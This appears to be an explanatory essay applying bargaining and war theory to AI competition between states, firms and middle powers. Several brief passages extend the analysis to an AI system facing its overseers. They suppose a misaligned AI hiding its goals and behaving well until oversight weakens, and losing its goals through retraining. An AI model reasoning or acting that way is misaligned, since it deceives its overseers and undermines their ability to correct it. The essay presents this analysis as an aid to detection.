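# How weaker actors should deal with stronger rivals in AI competition

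## Who counts as the weaker rival, and what can it choose?

In artificial intelligence (AI) competition, the weaker side, or challenger, is the party that would probably lose an open contest held today. It may be behind in AI or under the control of someone stronger. In the meantime, the stronger side can watch, restrain or punish it. Most of the concepts for how a challenger should deal with its rival come from the study of war and bargaining between states. Writers on AI also apply them to companies, to governments without advanced AI of their own and, though they fit less well, to AI systems under human supervision.

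A weaker state might have AI models some months behind its rival's best. China is roughly in this position now. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023. The state's leaders might then learn that the rival may soon automate AI research itself, so that each system helps to build a better one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks it plausible that in such a feedback loop "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The leaders would have to decide what to do without knowing whether he is right. If he is, they have only a short time in which their opposition could still affect the outcome. If he is wrong, an attack or an ultimatum now would risk a major war over a lead that was going to fade anyway.

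### What the leader might win

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. A single AGI system could keep a firm's accounts, debug its software and draft its patents about as well as specialists do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at such work, and might for instance design in a week a weapon that would take a national laboratory ten years. Definitions vary. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller counts a system as AGI only if it can also improve itself and create new applications on its own. Enthusiasts base their forecasts of explosive growth and new military power on that ability.

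A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no coalition of others could constrain its holder. The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to an essay from the Lowy Institute, it meant a technology good enough for "complete world domination". A superintelligence might give its owner this advantage by crippling the enemy's command systems through cyberattack, or by improving itself until nobody else's science could keep up. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, as the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes.

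Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that anyone could reach such a position today. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), the state with superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks no state could be confident of doing that. Submarines and mobile launchers are very hard to find all at once, nobody can rehearse the attack under real conditions, and even a near-perfect missile shield wouldn't stop the victim from smuggling a bomb into a harbour. But Aschenbrenner believes the advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes one way this could happen, in which robot factories produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

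Fearon's argument is more convincing when the follower has a well-dispersed arsenal, but it gives little reassurance to a state without one. A leader could also ruin its rival economically without coming close to world domination. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models that milder case. In some of its simulations, technology spreads and early leads shrink, while in others, feedback passes a critical threshold and even a modest lead compounds.

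Leaders will act on their fears in any case. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) expresses doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, but warns that adversaries could accept a risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from getting one. Mueller likewise thinks beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than the actual rate of progress.

A follower's best choice depends on the power shift it expects, meaning the change in each side's chance of winning a contest. Waiting helps a follower that has a 30 per cent chance of winning today and expects 50 per cent in five years. A follower with the same chance today that expects 5 per cent should behave quite differently, because waiting hurts it. Strategic avoidance means putting off a contest, openly or by concealment, until one's chances improve. It makes sense only if they are going to improve. In RAND's simulations, a follower gains substantially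 more by acting while the economic gap is small than by trying to halt the leader's momentum later.

### Four unequal pairs

The first case is a follower facing a leader. A follower is behind in AI capability but still trying to catch up, and it may have other strengths, as China has its nuclear forces and industry. At worst it could lose its sovereignty, but it is more likely to lose rank, markets and some freedom of action. It can grow, and the leader cannot easily prevent that, partly because states can steal from AI companies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) places these companies at about level 2 or 3 on a security scale where reaching level 4 or 5 would take far more than a few months of quick fixes.

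A middle power is a state with real resources but no frontier AI programme able to rival those of the United States or China. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* counts much of Europe, Japan, India and Canada among them. Such a state can lose access to the best models, and in the extreme case its independence, even if it never joined the race. It can become more powerful, though hardly in frontier AI. The research group Forethought thinks it would be very hard for middle powers to catch up with the United States. It advises them to build what powerful AI will need (factories, robots, batteries, semiconductors) and, if they have nuclear weapons, to keep the ability to strike back after an attack. Waiting will not bring most of these states to parity, so they lack the usual reason to wait.

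An AI developer facing a bigger firm or a government could lose contracts, chips, staff, legal permission to sell or even the company itself, but unlike a state, it does not risk invasion. It can also grow far faster than a state and can turn to the courts, whereas states compete with no central authority above them, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) stress in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* takes the falling-out between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 as evidence that firms and the American state have found no stable balance. A company that is weaker than the US government may still be stronger than a small state, and the leading labs could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

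The fourth pair, an AI system and its human overseers, fits the scheme least well. The overseers can test the system, read what it produces, retrain it or shut it down. If the system has goals of its own, it can lose them in retraining or lose the chance to pursue them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expects advanced systems to have such goals, and concludes that a state's bid for dominance through AI may be fundamentally flawed, since the winner might not control the AI it used to win. A trained model also does not ordinarily become more capable by waiting. Its overseers build a successor, which may not share its goals, so the gains from waiting may go to a system that wants something different.

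### What the weaker side can do

A weaker side has six broad choices: confront, bargain, wait openly, wait in concealment, shelter behind an ally, or give up the contest.

Confrontation is an open contest by force, sabotage, legal defiance or ultimatum, and it need not involve an army. Mueller's list of ways to attack a rival's AI programme includes missile strikes, cyberattacks, subtle sabotage and assassination. Some of these take very few resources, which makes them attractive to a party that would lose a fight requiring more.

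Bargaining means giving something up in return for a promise. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, cite Carthage, which avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents. Talks can fail because of private information, when one side knows something about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't. They can also fail because of a commitment problem, when a side can't bind itself to keep a bargain once it has grown strong enough to break it.

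A weaker party can wait openly, neither fighting over its rival's lead nor hiding its own efforts. Mueller thinks China's leaders might choose this. As "fast followers", they could let the Americans reach AGI first and expect China to make better use of the technology afterwards. They would presumably still spy, but attacking American laboratories would make little sense if China planned to rely on their discoveries.

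A follower that waits in concealment also hides its growth. It might disguise its largest data centres, or publish only its second-best models. Most of the precedents are nuclear. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq took measures to limit its nuclear programme's exposure to attack, which *Striking First* (Mueller, Castillo and colleagues, 2006) judges to have been very successful.

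Sheltering means relying on a stronger party's protection or technology. According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI, and used its capital and energy resources to get good terms. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the extreme version the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the patron reaches superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a ruinous war on the way, and goes on respecting a client it no longer needs. Sheltering is easier to recommend for the next five years than for a world in which the patron has won outright.

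Strategists discuss giving up the contest less than any other choice. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Iran was less willing to give up its own. *Striking First* describes this as unsurprising, since weaker states are easier to intimidate and larger ones can build in ways that are harder to bomb. A party that leaves a race can still protect itself against those who stay in. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, urge the United States to become resilient enough to survive whatever comes of the race, rather than try to win it or slow it. They wrote for the leader, but much of their advice would also suit a country with no hope of leading.

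Real policies mix these choices. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* suggests that middle powers might specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several suppliers. A government could do three of the four at once.

### Threats and first strikes

All six choices expose the weaker side to attack or pressure, so it will want deterrence, which means preventing an act by making the rival expect to lose more than it gains. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, takes the requirements from the strategist Thomas Schelling. The threat must be clear, credible and aimed at something the adversary values, and the adversary must believe it will escape harm if it holds back. The need for clarity makes concealment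 a problem, because a strength the rival doesn't know about can't deter it. Demanding that the leader halt a training programme already under way counts as compellence rather than deterrence, since the leader would have to change course.

Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, such as blacking out an attacker's cities if it strikes the defender's data centres. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed, for instance by spreading the computing over forty hardened sites. Denial costs money up front, and Mueller warns that states weaker than their rivals will find it hard to defend themselves. Punishment can be cheaper, but the adversary has to believe the threat, and it does little against an attacker who expects to remain anonymous.

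A threat to retaliate in kind has another weakness against a follower, because a state that is losing the race might welcome the destruction of its own AI sector if the leader's were destroyed too. Sabotage is also how rivals would respond to any bid for AI dominance under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence regime that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose.

Strategists distinguish two kinds of first strike. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. German leaders in 1914 overestimated Russia's growth, and their belief that industrialisation would soon make Russia too powerful to defeat helped push them into war. A preemptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker believes is coming anyway, as when Israel struck the Egyptian air force in 1967. *Striking First* treats the 1967 war as arguably the only unambiguous case of preemption in a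 century. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence and usually rejects preventive ones.

A follower that bombed the leader's data centres because it expected to be helpless in two years would be attacking preventively. The attack would be preemptive if the follower had intercepted orders for a disabling cyberattack that night. Mueller notes that a state that already had AGI might also strike preventively, to preserve its advantage. This is a constant danger for any actor that plans to wait and grow stronger.

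### Prudence and the common good

Advice to the weaker side is about which course leaves that side best off, given what it knows. Arguments about AI races often confuse this with the separate question of which course is best for everyone, including rivals and bystanders. A follower that steals its rival's models and develops them in secret may be acting prudently while raising the odds of an accident that would harm every country. The Emirates may have benefited from aligning with Washington, but their investments also help the United States reinforce its dominance, as Chatham House observes. That does not help states that hoped for a more even distribution of power.

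Two rivals can each act sensibly and still both end up worse off. In war, for example, both sides would usually do better if the expected loser made concessions to the expected winner and nobody fought. Yet Baliga and Sjöström show that a government that wants only security may attack first because it cannot be sure the other side will hold back.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends game models of the race to include misuse, proliferation and misalignment (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended), and argues that such risks could create conditions for cooperation. A follower that believes these risks threaten it as well as the leader has a selfish reason to want the leader to slow down. It also has some selfish reason to slow down itself, though the strength of that reason depends on whether it thinks its own restraint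 would change anything.

Suppose an AI system has goals that its overseers would correct if they knew of them. Behaving well until oversight weakens might then be prudent for the system but very bad for the people relying on it. An analysis of when such waiting benefits the system is useful mainly to the people who have to detect it.

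## Why do rational rivals fight instead of bargaining?

War destroys things that both sides want, so rivals would usually both gain by agreeing to its likely outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments that understand this still go to war. He thought the usual answers didn't answer this question. The lack of a world government explains why nobody stops a state from attacking, but not why the state would prefer war to a less destructive deal. A government may also expect to gain more from war than it loses, but that doesn't explain why it fights, since it might gain even more from a settlement.

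### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, two states disagree over something they can divide, such as territory or markets, with a total value of 1. If they go to war, the weaker side wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Whoever wins, war also causes losses of c to the weaker side and k to the stronger side. On average, then, war is worth p − c to the weaker side and 1 − p − k to the stronger side. The weaker side should accept any share larger than p − c, and the stronger side should be willing to concede any share smaller than p + k. The shares between those limits make up the bargaining range. Its width is c + k, the combined losses from war, so as long as fighting causes some loss, there are deals that both sides prefer to it.

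Suppose two sides are competing for a prize worth 1. The weaker side would win a war with probability 0.2, and fighting would inflict losses of 0.1 on each side. The weaker side can then expect 0.1 from fighting and the stronger side 0.7, so both would prefer any split that gives the weaker side between 0.1 and 0.3. If the stronger side can make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer, the weaker side will get little more than 0.1. If the weaker side can seize something and dare its rival to take it back, it may get nearly 0.3. Even a side that would probably lose a war can hold out for something, because its rival would suffer losses in beating it.

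The model measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize. A war that kills thousands has a high cost if the prize is an uninhabited island and a lower one if the prize is national survival. The bargaining range therefore narrows as the stakes rise, so it would shrink if leaders came to believe that the winner of an AI race will take everything.

### Secrets and bluffs

Rivals can fail to find a deal within the range if they disagree about each side's chance of winning. Suppose the weaker side has secretly built cyberweapons and puts its own chance at 0.5, while the stronger side still believes it is 0.2. The weaker side now wants at least 0.4, but its rival will concede at most 0.3, so no deal satisfies both. This happens whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 by more than the combined cost of war. Here the estimates are 0.5 and 0.8, which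 exceed 1 by 0.3, while the combined cost is 0.2.

Fearon's explanation needs a motive to misrepresent as well as a secret, because otherwise the weaker side could reveal its weapons and get better terms. A state with no cyberweapons would also like its rival to believe it had them, so announcing them proves nothing. Proving it by showing a weapon might leave the state worse off, since the rival could then repair the weakness the weapon exploits. Any party with a hidden build-up faces the same difficulty.

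Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, partly because Japanese intelligence knew far more about Russian weaknesses in the region than the Russians knew about the Japanese army. Most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise, but Japan had no good way to convince Russia of its strength. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

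Governments can also be wrong about each other's willingness to fight. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A warning is more credible if a bluffer would hesitate to give it. To show they are serious, governments can mobilise troops, station soldiers abroad or make public threats that would humiliate them if they backed down. Such signals often work because they make war more likely.

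A stronger side may knowingly risk war because it can't tell how much its opponent would lose by fighting. Suppose both agree that the weaker side has a 0.2 chance of winning, but the weaker side's losses from fighting could be either 0.1 or just 0.02. A final offer of 0.18 would satisfy it in either case and leave the stronger side with 0.82. An offer of 0.1 would leave the stronger side with 0.9 if the weaker side's losses would be 0.1. Otherwise it would start a war, worth 0.7 to the stronger side after its own losses. The low offer is better on average if the chance that the weaker side faces the higher losses is above 60 per cent. If that chance is 70 per cent, the stronger side would rationally accept a 30 per cent chance of war.

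Baliga and Sjöström explain that the prospects for peace depend on which facts the rivals keep secret. If the rivals know the odds and hide only their costs, a mediator can propose a split that matches the odds, 0.2 to 0.8, and each side will prefer it to war whatever its costs. If they hide their strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. Strong parties need larger shares to accept peace, and weak parties would pretend to be strong to get those shares unless doing so carried some risk of war.

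Bargaining looks harder in AI competition. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. One side could also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks, so both might expect to win.

Private information doesn't explain every war, though. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) points out that fighters in a civil war usually know each other's strength well after a few years, yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted a decade or more. Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of Hitler's aims. Fearon himself knew of no clear case in which a government concluded from a rival's stubbornness in a crisis that the rival was militarily stronger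 than it had thought. He suspected leaders often disagree about the odds of winning because war is complicated and they reason imperfectly. That seems plausible for AI too, since analysts with the same information disagree widely about how AI will affect military power.

*War Is in the Error Term* raises a different objection, that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. If so, explaining why a particular war broke out is rather like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The model is more useful for identifying dangerous situations than for predicting which will end in war.

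### Prizes that nobody can split

Some prizes seem impossible to divide. Only one prince can sit on a throne, and only one country can be the first to build superintelligence. If the weaker side must get everything or nothing, the two sides cannot settle on a share between 0.1 and 0.3.

Fearon accepts the logic but finds it less convincing than his other explanations. Governments can usually offer money or concessions on other issues, and they could even draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid wars. A country that comes second in the race to superintelligence could likewise receive part of the income from it, or a say in how the winner uses it.

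Powell goes further and argues that indivisible prizes are not a separate cause of war. In the example, the rivals could hold a lottery that gives the weaker side a 0.2 chance of the whole prize. Both sides should prefer this to war because it gives them the same odds without the damage of fighting. But the loser might fight rather than hand over the prize.

### Promises that a stronger party would break

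Commitment problems can cause war even when neither side has any secrets. For example, two rivals might compete for a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, valuing both periods equally. A war would reduce each side's total payoff by 0.1 and settle who gets the prize in both periods. The weaker side's chance of winning is 0.2 now but will rise to 0.7 in the second period.

If the stronger side fights now, it can expect 0.8 of each prize, minus 0.1 in losses from war, for a total of 1.5. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole first prize plus whatever share of the second the weaker side will concede. By then, the weaker side could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting, so it will not settle for less. The stronger side attacks because peace would give it at most 0.4 of the second prize, or 1.4 in total.

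Both sides would have preferred a deal. War now is worth only 0.3 to the weaker side, so it would accept 0.4 over the two periods and leave its rival with 1.6. The weaker side would have to promise to take no more than 0.4 of the second prize, but it has no reason to keep that promise once it can get 0.6 by fighting. If its chance of winning were to rise to less than 0.6, the stronger side could get more than 1.5 from peace and would have no need to attack.

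Those figures assume that the second round of bargaining goes as well as possible for the stronger side. In Fearon's version, the rising side makes the demands and would leave its rival only 0.2 of the second prize. Any rise above 0.4 would then lead the rival to attack. A follower that expects to demand most of the prize later is therefore in more danger now.

According to Fearon, a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be invaded. German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilise their Austrian ally. Russia could have promised restraint, but everyone knew it would be tempted to push harder once Austria had no choice but to give way. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, because Germany at first hoped Russia would back down.

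Rising states have one remedy that doesn't depend on trust, which is to give away or limit some of the sources of their future strength. In the example, a follower that visibly kept its chance below 0.6 would be safe. European powers that took territory sometimes did something similar by allowing their rivals compensating gains.

### How large must the shift be?

Powell gives a general condition for bargaining to break down:

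δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁(t) is what the rising side could secure by fighting now, and M₁(t + 1) is what it could secure by fighting in the next period. M₂(t) is what the declining side could secure by fighting now. B is the value of everything still to be divided, and δ is the weight both sides give to the next period compared with this one. The left side of the formula is the growth in the rising side's power, and the right side is what the rivals would save by not fighting. War follows if the growth is larger than the saving. In the two-period example, the growth is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and the saving is 2 − (0.3 + 1.5) = 0.2.

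Powell also considers patient rivals dividing an endless stream of prizes. If war would destroy a fifth of the stream, a sudden power shift leads to war only when it exceeds 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half the stream or more, no shift is large enough to cause war. This is one explanation for why nuclear weapons discourage preventive war. It also suggests why a state might be more tempted by sabotage or a limited cyberattack, if it believed the damage would stay contained.

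Powell stresses large, rapid shifts, but the political scientist Colin Krainin has argued that slow ones can also cause preventive war if they continue for long enough. Suppose that war would destroy a fifth of the same long stream, and that the weaker side's chance of winning rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in three steps of 0.1. No single step is big enough to justify war. But a war now would bring the stronger side 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the stream. If it waits until the weaker side's chance reaches 0.5, it can keep at most 0.6, because the weaker side could get 0.4 by fighting. A patient stronger side would therefore attack before the first step. So catching up gradually doesn't guarantee a follower's safety. The stronger side will also consider where the growth is likely to end, unless its leaders care little about the distant future.

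Rivals may not know how far power will shift. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, study rivals who can't be sure when a new weapon will arrive. They find that war is more likely if the expected shift is large, probable and lasting. If the weaker side's chance of winning in the two-period example might either rise to 0.7 or stay at 0.2, the stronger side gains by attacking only if it thinks the rise is more than 80 per cent likely.

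In 1946 Harry Truman knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build an atomic bomb, and he wrote a private note about dropping one on Stalin. He did not act, and the Soviets tested their bomb three years later. Bas and Coe argue that he hesitated partly because Americans believed the Soviets would need much longer. Other historians emphasise moral qualms or the country's unreadiness for war. Applied to AI, their model suggests that a follower is safer while forecasts of its progress are vague and disputed, and less safe if its rival sees clear evidence that it is about to make a leap in capability.

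### Surprise attacks and dangerous concessions

Two other situations create commitment problems. In the first, each side gains by striking first. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Suppose the weaker side would win with probability 0.35 if it struck first, but only 0.1 if the stronger side did. The weaker side will attack unless it gets at least 0.25 of the prize, and the stronger side will attack unless the weaker side gets no more than 0.2, so no split keeps both from attacking. Some writers think people and a misaligned AI could face the same problem.

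Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to rule out peace. Even the leaders of 1914, who held extreme views about that advantage, had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks the advantage is more likely to narrow the range of possible deals, which makes other problems harder to solve.

In the remaining situation, a concession would itself make the other side stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands that he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Powell finds that such bargaining can succeed if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, because the rivals can keep adjusting the terms. A concession that shifts it suddenly is much more dangerous. By that reasoning, it would be safer for a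 leader to sell a follower a modest number of chips each year than to hand over a copy of its best model.

### Promises made before a decisive advantage

Superintelligence could create an extreme commitment problem. The leader in the race might promise to share the wealth and leave other governments alone if it wins. During the race, its rivals could use sanctions, hostile alliances or war to punish it for breaking its word. But once the leader had a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could enforce the promise. Even if the leader were sincere, its rivals would depend on its goodwill and that of every government that succeeded it.

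Here the weaker side is the one losing power, and it may have reason to attack even though it would probably lose. Suppose again that war now would destroy a fifth of a long stream of prizes. With a 0.2 chance of winning, the weaker side can expect 0.16 of the stream from fighting. If the leader later became certain to win, but war would still destroy a fifth of the stream, the leader might concede up to 0.2 to avoid it. That is more than the weaker side can expect from fighting now, so a deal is possible. But if the leader could later win without any damage, it would have no such reason to concede anything. Even a small chance of victory now would then be worth more to the weaker side than any peace it could count on.

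The leader could try to compensate a rival in advance, but it might have only months to make up for decades of helplessness. It would do better to give the rival something that would still protect the rival afterwards, such as access to the AI itself, although the leader would then give up some of its advantage.

This reasoning is sound if a decisive advantage is coming, everyone can see it coming, and an attack could stop it, but all three conditions are doubtful. Fearon argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that the threat of nuclear retaliation would survive even superintelligence. If so, a nuclear-armed follower would still have some way to punish broken promises. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might not eliminate a rival's AI programme, and that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going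 to war over seemingly harmless research. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

*Demonstrating Restraint* argues that it would be hard, though perhaps not impossible, for the United States to reassure rivals who are very confident that it will gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. Less confident rivals should be easier to reassure, because restraint only has to make peace look better to them than a very dangerous war. For now, the second case seems closer to reality.

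### Factions and gamblers

Fearon treats each state as a single actor, but the people who decide on war often don't suffer its losses. In Powell's model, the faction in power may fight to keep its position. Suppose a government would win a war with probability 0.8, war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and the opposition must receive a fifth of whatever the state ends up with. Victory would raise the government's chance of staying in power from 0.5 to 0.9. Fighting is then worth about 0.47 of the prize to the ruling faction, while the best peace the other state would accept is worth 0.42. The faction goes to war even though the country as a whole would gain from a deal. A weaker side that studies only its rival's national interest could overlook this danger. In AI, it would also need to know what the rival's companies and security agencies stand to gain.

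Fearon's assumption about risk matters too. He assumes that leaders would take half the prize for certain at least as readily as a fifty-fifty chance of all or nothing. Cautious leaders make peace easier, because they will accept a smaller share to avoid a gamble. A desperate or reckless leader may prefer the gamble. Suppose the weaker side cares so much about total victory that it values a share of x at x². In the original example, war would still be worth 0.1 to it, but it would now need a peaceful share of about 0.32 to match that. The stronger side will concede no more than 0.3, so no ordinary split can prevent war. Fearon thinks few leaders have had such preferences, with Hitler as a possible exception. Powell replies that even a gambler should prefer a lottery to a destructive war with the same odds, if both sides could be trusted to honour the result.

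The basic model also ignores the cost of keeping the peace. Suppose a state holds 90% of the prize but must spend 30% of the total every year to deter an attack, which leaves it with 60%. If it has an 80% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the prize, and victory would remove the need for that spending, then the war has an expected value of 64%, more than peace. Powell thinks President Eisenhower considered a choice of this kind. In 1953 Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

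## When does waiting beat acting now?

A weaker side that expects its odds to improve gives up that improvement if it fights now. This argument for strategic avoidance applies to aggressive governments as much as to timid ones. In The American Interest in 2018, the historian Hal Brands asked why a country whose position keeps improving would risk a premature showdown when it could avoid confrontation until it had overtaken its rival and others gave way without a fight. Brands thought China's leaders still saw things roughly this way, since they preferred small steps, such as building islands in the South China Sea, to dramatic moves.

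### Choosing a date

The value of planning to challenge the stronger side at time t depends on the chance that the rival hasn't stopped the weaker side by then, how much the weaker side cares about later gains, and how well it can expect to do:

V(t) = (1 − h)ᵗ × δᵗ × R(t)

Here h is the risk in each period that the rival stops the weaker side, for instance by bombing its laboratories or cutting off its chips. The discount factor δ is the weight on the next period, as in Powell's condition. R(t) is the expected result of a contest at time t. If a win is worth 100 and a loss is worth −100, then R(t) = 100p − 100(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning at that time. Never challenging is worth 0, and a plan that the rival stops is also set at 0 for now.

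Suppose first that the odds never change. With a constant 0.6 chance of winning, a contest is worth 20 today. If h is 5 per cent and δ is 0.95, it is worth 18 after one period and 16 after two, so the weaker side should act at once. With a constant 0.4 chance, a contest has an expected result of −20 whenever it happens, so the weaker side should never start one. Waiting for a better moment therefore makes sense only if the weaker side expects to learn something that would change its estimate of the odds.

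Now suppose the chance of winning starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 a period until it reaches 0.9. The discount factor is still 0.95.

| Period | Chance of winning | Expected result of a contest | Value today with a 5% risk per period | Value today with a 30% risk per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 20 | 13.3 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 40 | 23.9 | 5.2 |
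| 6 | 0.8 | 60 | 32.4 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 80 | 39.0 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 80 | 35.2 | 3.1 |

If the risk of the rival stopping the weaker side is 5 per cent per period, the best time to challenge is period 7, when the odds stop improving, and the plan is worth about 39. If the risk is 30 per cent, the best time is period 5, but the plan is worth only about 5 because there is an 83 per cent chance that the rival will have stopped the weaker side by then. If the rival offers a settlement worth 30 today, the weaker side should turn it down in the first case and take it in the second. The settlement is better once the risk passes about 8.5 per cent per period, provided the rival can be trusted to keep it.

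Waiting one more period is worthwhile only if the expected result grows enough to make up for the risk and the delay. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, it must grow by about 11 per cent when the risk is 5 per cent, and by about 50 per cent when the risk is 30 per cent. Less patient actors have less reason to wait. If δ were 0.8, the plan with the 5 per cent risk would be worth only about 12, and the settlement would be better.

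The example favours waiting because it assumes that the side that waits loses nothing if the rival stops its plan. If the rival's intervention were as bad as losing a war, the value of waiting until period 7 would fall from 39 to about 14, and the settlement would be the better choice even at a 5 per cent risk. A company whose secret project would end in a fine can therefore reasonably take more risk than a government that would face an invasion.

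Real odds of winning also rise less smoothly. Foulon and colleagues, who compared China's challenge to the United States with Spain's to Portugal and Germany's to Britain, argue that a rising state escalates only if it has turned its economic growth into advanced military capabilities and believes that the leading state lacks resolve. A country could therefore wait for years, growing richer, before its chance of winning improved much.

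### When the stronger side gives way

The formula assumes that waiting ends in a fight, but the rival may prefer to make concessions if the weaker side grows enough. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (Kim and Morrow, 1992) models a rising state that must decide when to challenge a declining one, and a declining state that must decide whether to resist.

The lecture notes *War and Power* work through a version of their model in which time runs from −1 to 1 and two states are equally powerful at 0. The states share a prize that yields 1 per unit of time, so it is worth 2 over the whole transition. A war divides the prize for the remaining time according to the balance of power when the war begins. If the declining state gives way instead, it avoids the losses from war, but its share keeps shrinking as its rival grows stronger. It has a reason to fight because war would lock in a better division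 before its power declines further.

If the declining state is indifferent to risk, it resists a challenge at time t as long as

γ(1 − t)²/12 > C

where γ is how fast the rising state gains on it and C is what the war would cost it. Suppose γ is 0.9, so that the share the rising state could expect from a war grows from 0.35 to 0.65 over the transition. If war would cost the declining state 0.075, it resists until the two are equal and gives way from then on. If war would cost it 0.3 or more, it never resists at all. Cheap wars and fast decline make it hold out for longer. By this logic, a leader in AI that thought it could disable a follower's data centres cheaply would put up with fewer demands than one that expected a nuclear crisis.

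Once the declining state is ready to give way, the rising state should press its demands, because it gets concessions without a war. Before then, it has to compare fighting with accepting its current share of the prize. Suppose its rival will give way at time 0, the midpoint. If the rising state currently gets only 0.05 of the prize, waiting from the start brings it 0.05 in the first half and 0.575 in the second, for a total of 0.625. War at the start would bring it 0.7 minus its costs, so it should fight if those costs are below 0.075. If it currently gets 0.2 of the prize, waiting brings it 0.775, so it should wait even if war had no costs.

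A state that is bound to grow may still fight early if its present situation is bad enough. Kim and Morrow's calculations support this for most of the values they consider typical. The rising state is more willing to fight if it dislikes the status quo, tolerates risk, expects to lose little in a war and is growing slowly. A stronger side that wants its rival to keep waiting could try to make waiting more bearable.

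Kim and Morrow see nothing special about two states becoming equally strong. When a state predictably grows from 60 to 70 per cent of a rival's strength, this should produce new demands and concessions just as overtaking the rival does, so grievances shouldn't build up until they cause a great war. They also think states don't start wars they expect to be long and bloody. Power shifts can cause small wars, which sometimes become large ones when other countries join in.

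Some of their other results are fragile, including their conclusion that a more cautious declining state would usually resist for longer. *War and Power* uses a different formula for the declining state's preferences, at least as plausible as theirs, and mostly gets the opposite result. So a challenger shouldn't base its timing on its rival's supposed caution.

### Stalling for time

In Kim and Morrow's model, everyone can see the power shift coming. A challenger may do better if its rival can't tell whether the challenger is gaining power or is merely slow. *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation* (Dong 2023) studies states that drag out talks while they arm or look for allies, and blame the delay on illness, bureaucracy or bad communications.

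Dong's model has two kinds of state. The first stalls because it will become much stronger if the talks drag on. The second won't become much stronger and wants a quick agreement because it dislikes the status quo, but accidents sometimes delay its talks too. During a delay, the rival doesn't know which kind of state it faces. It wants to attack the first kind before the shift in power is complete, but to keep negotiating with the second.

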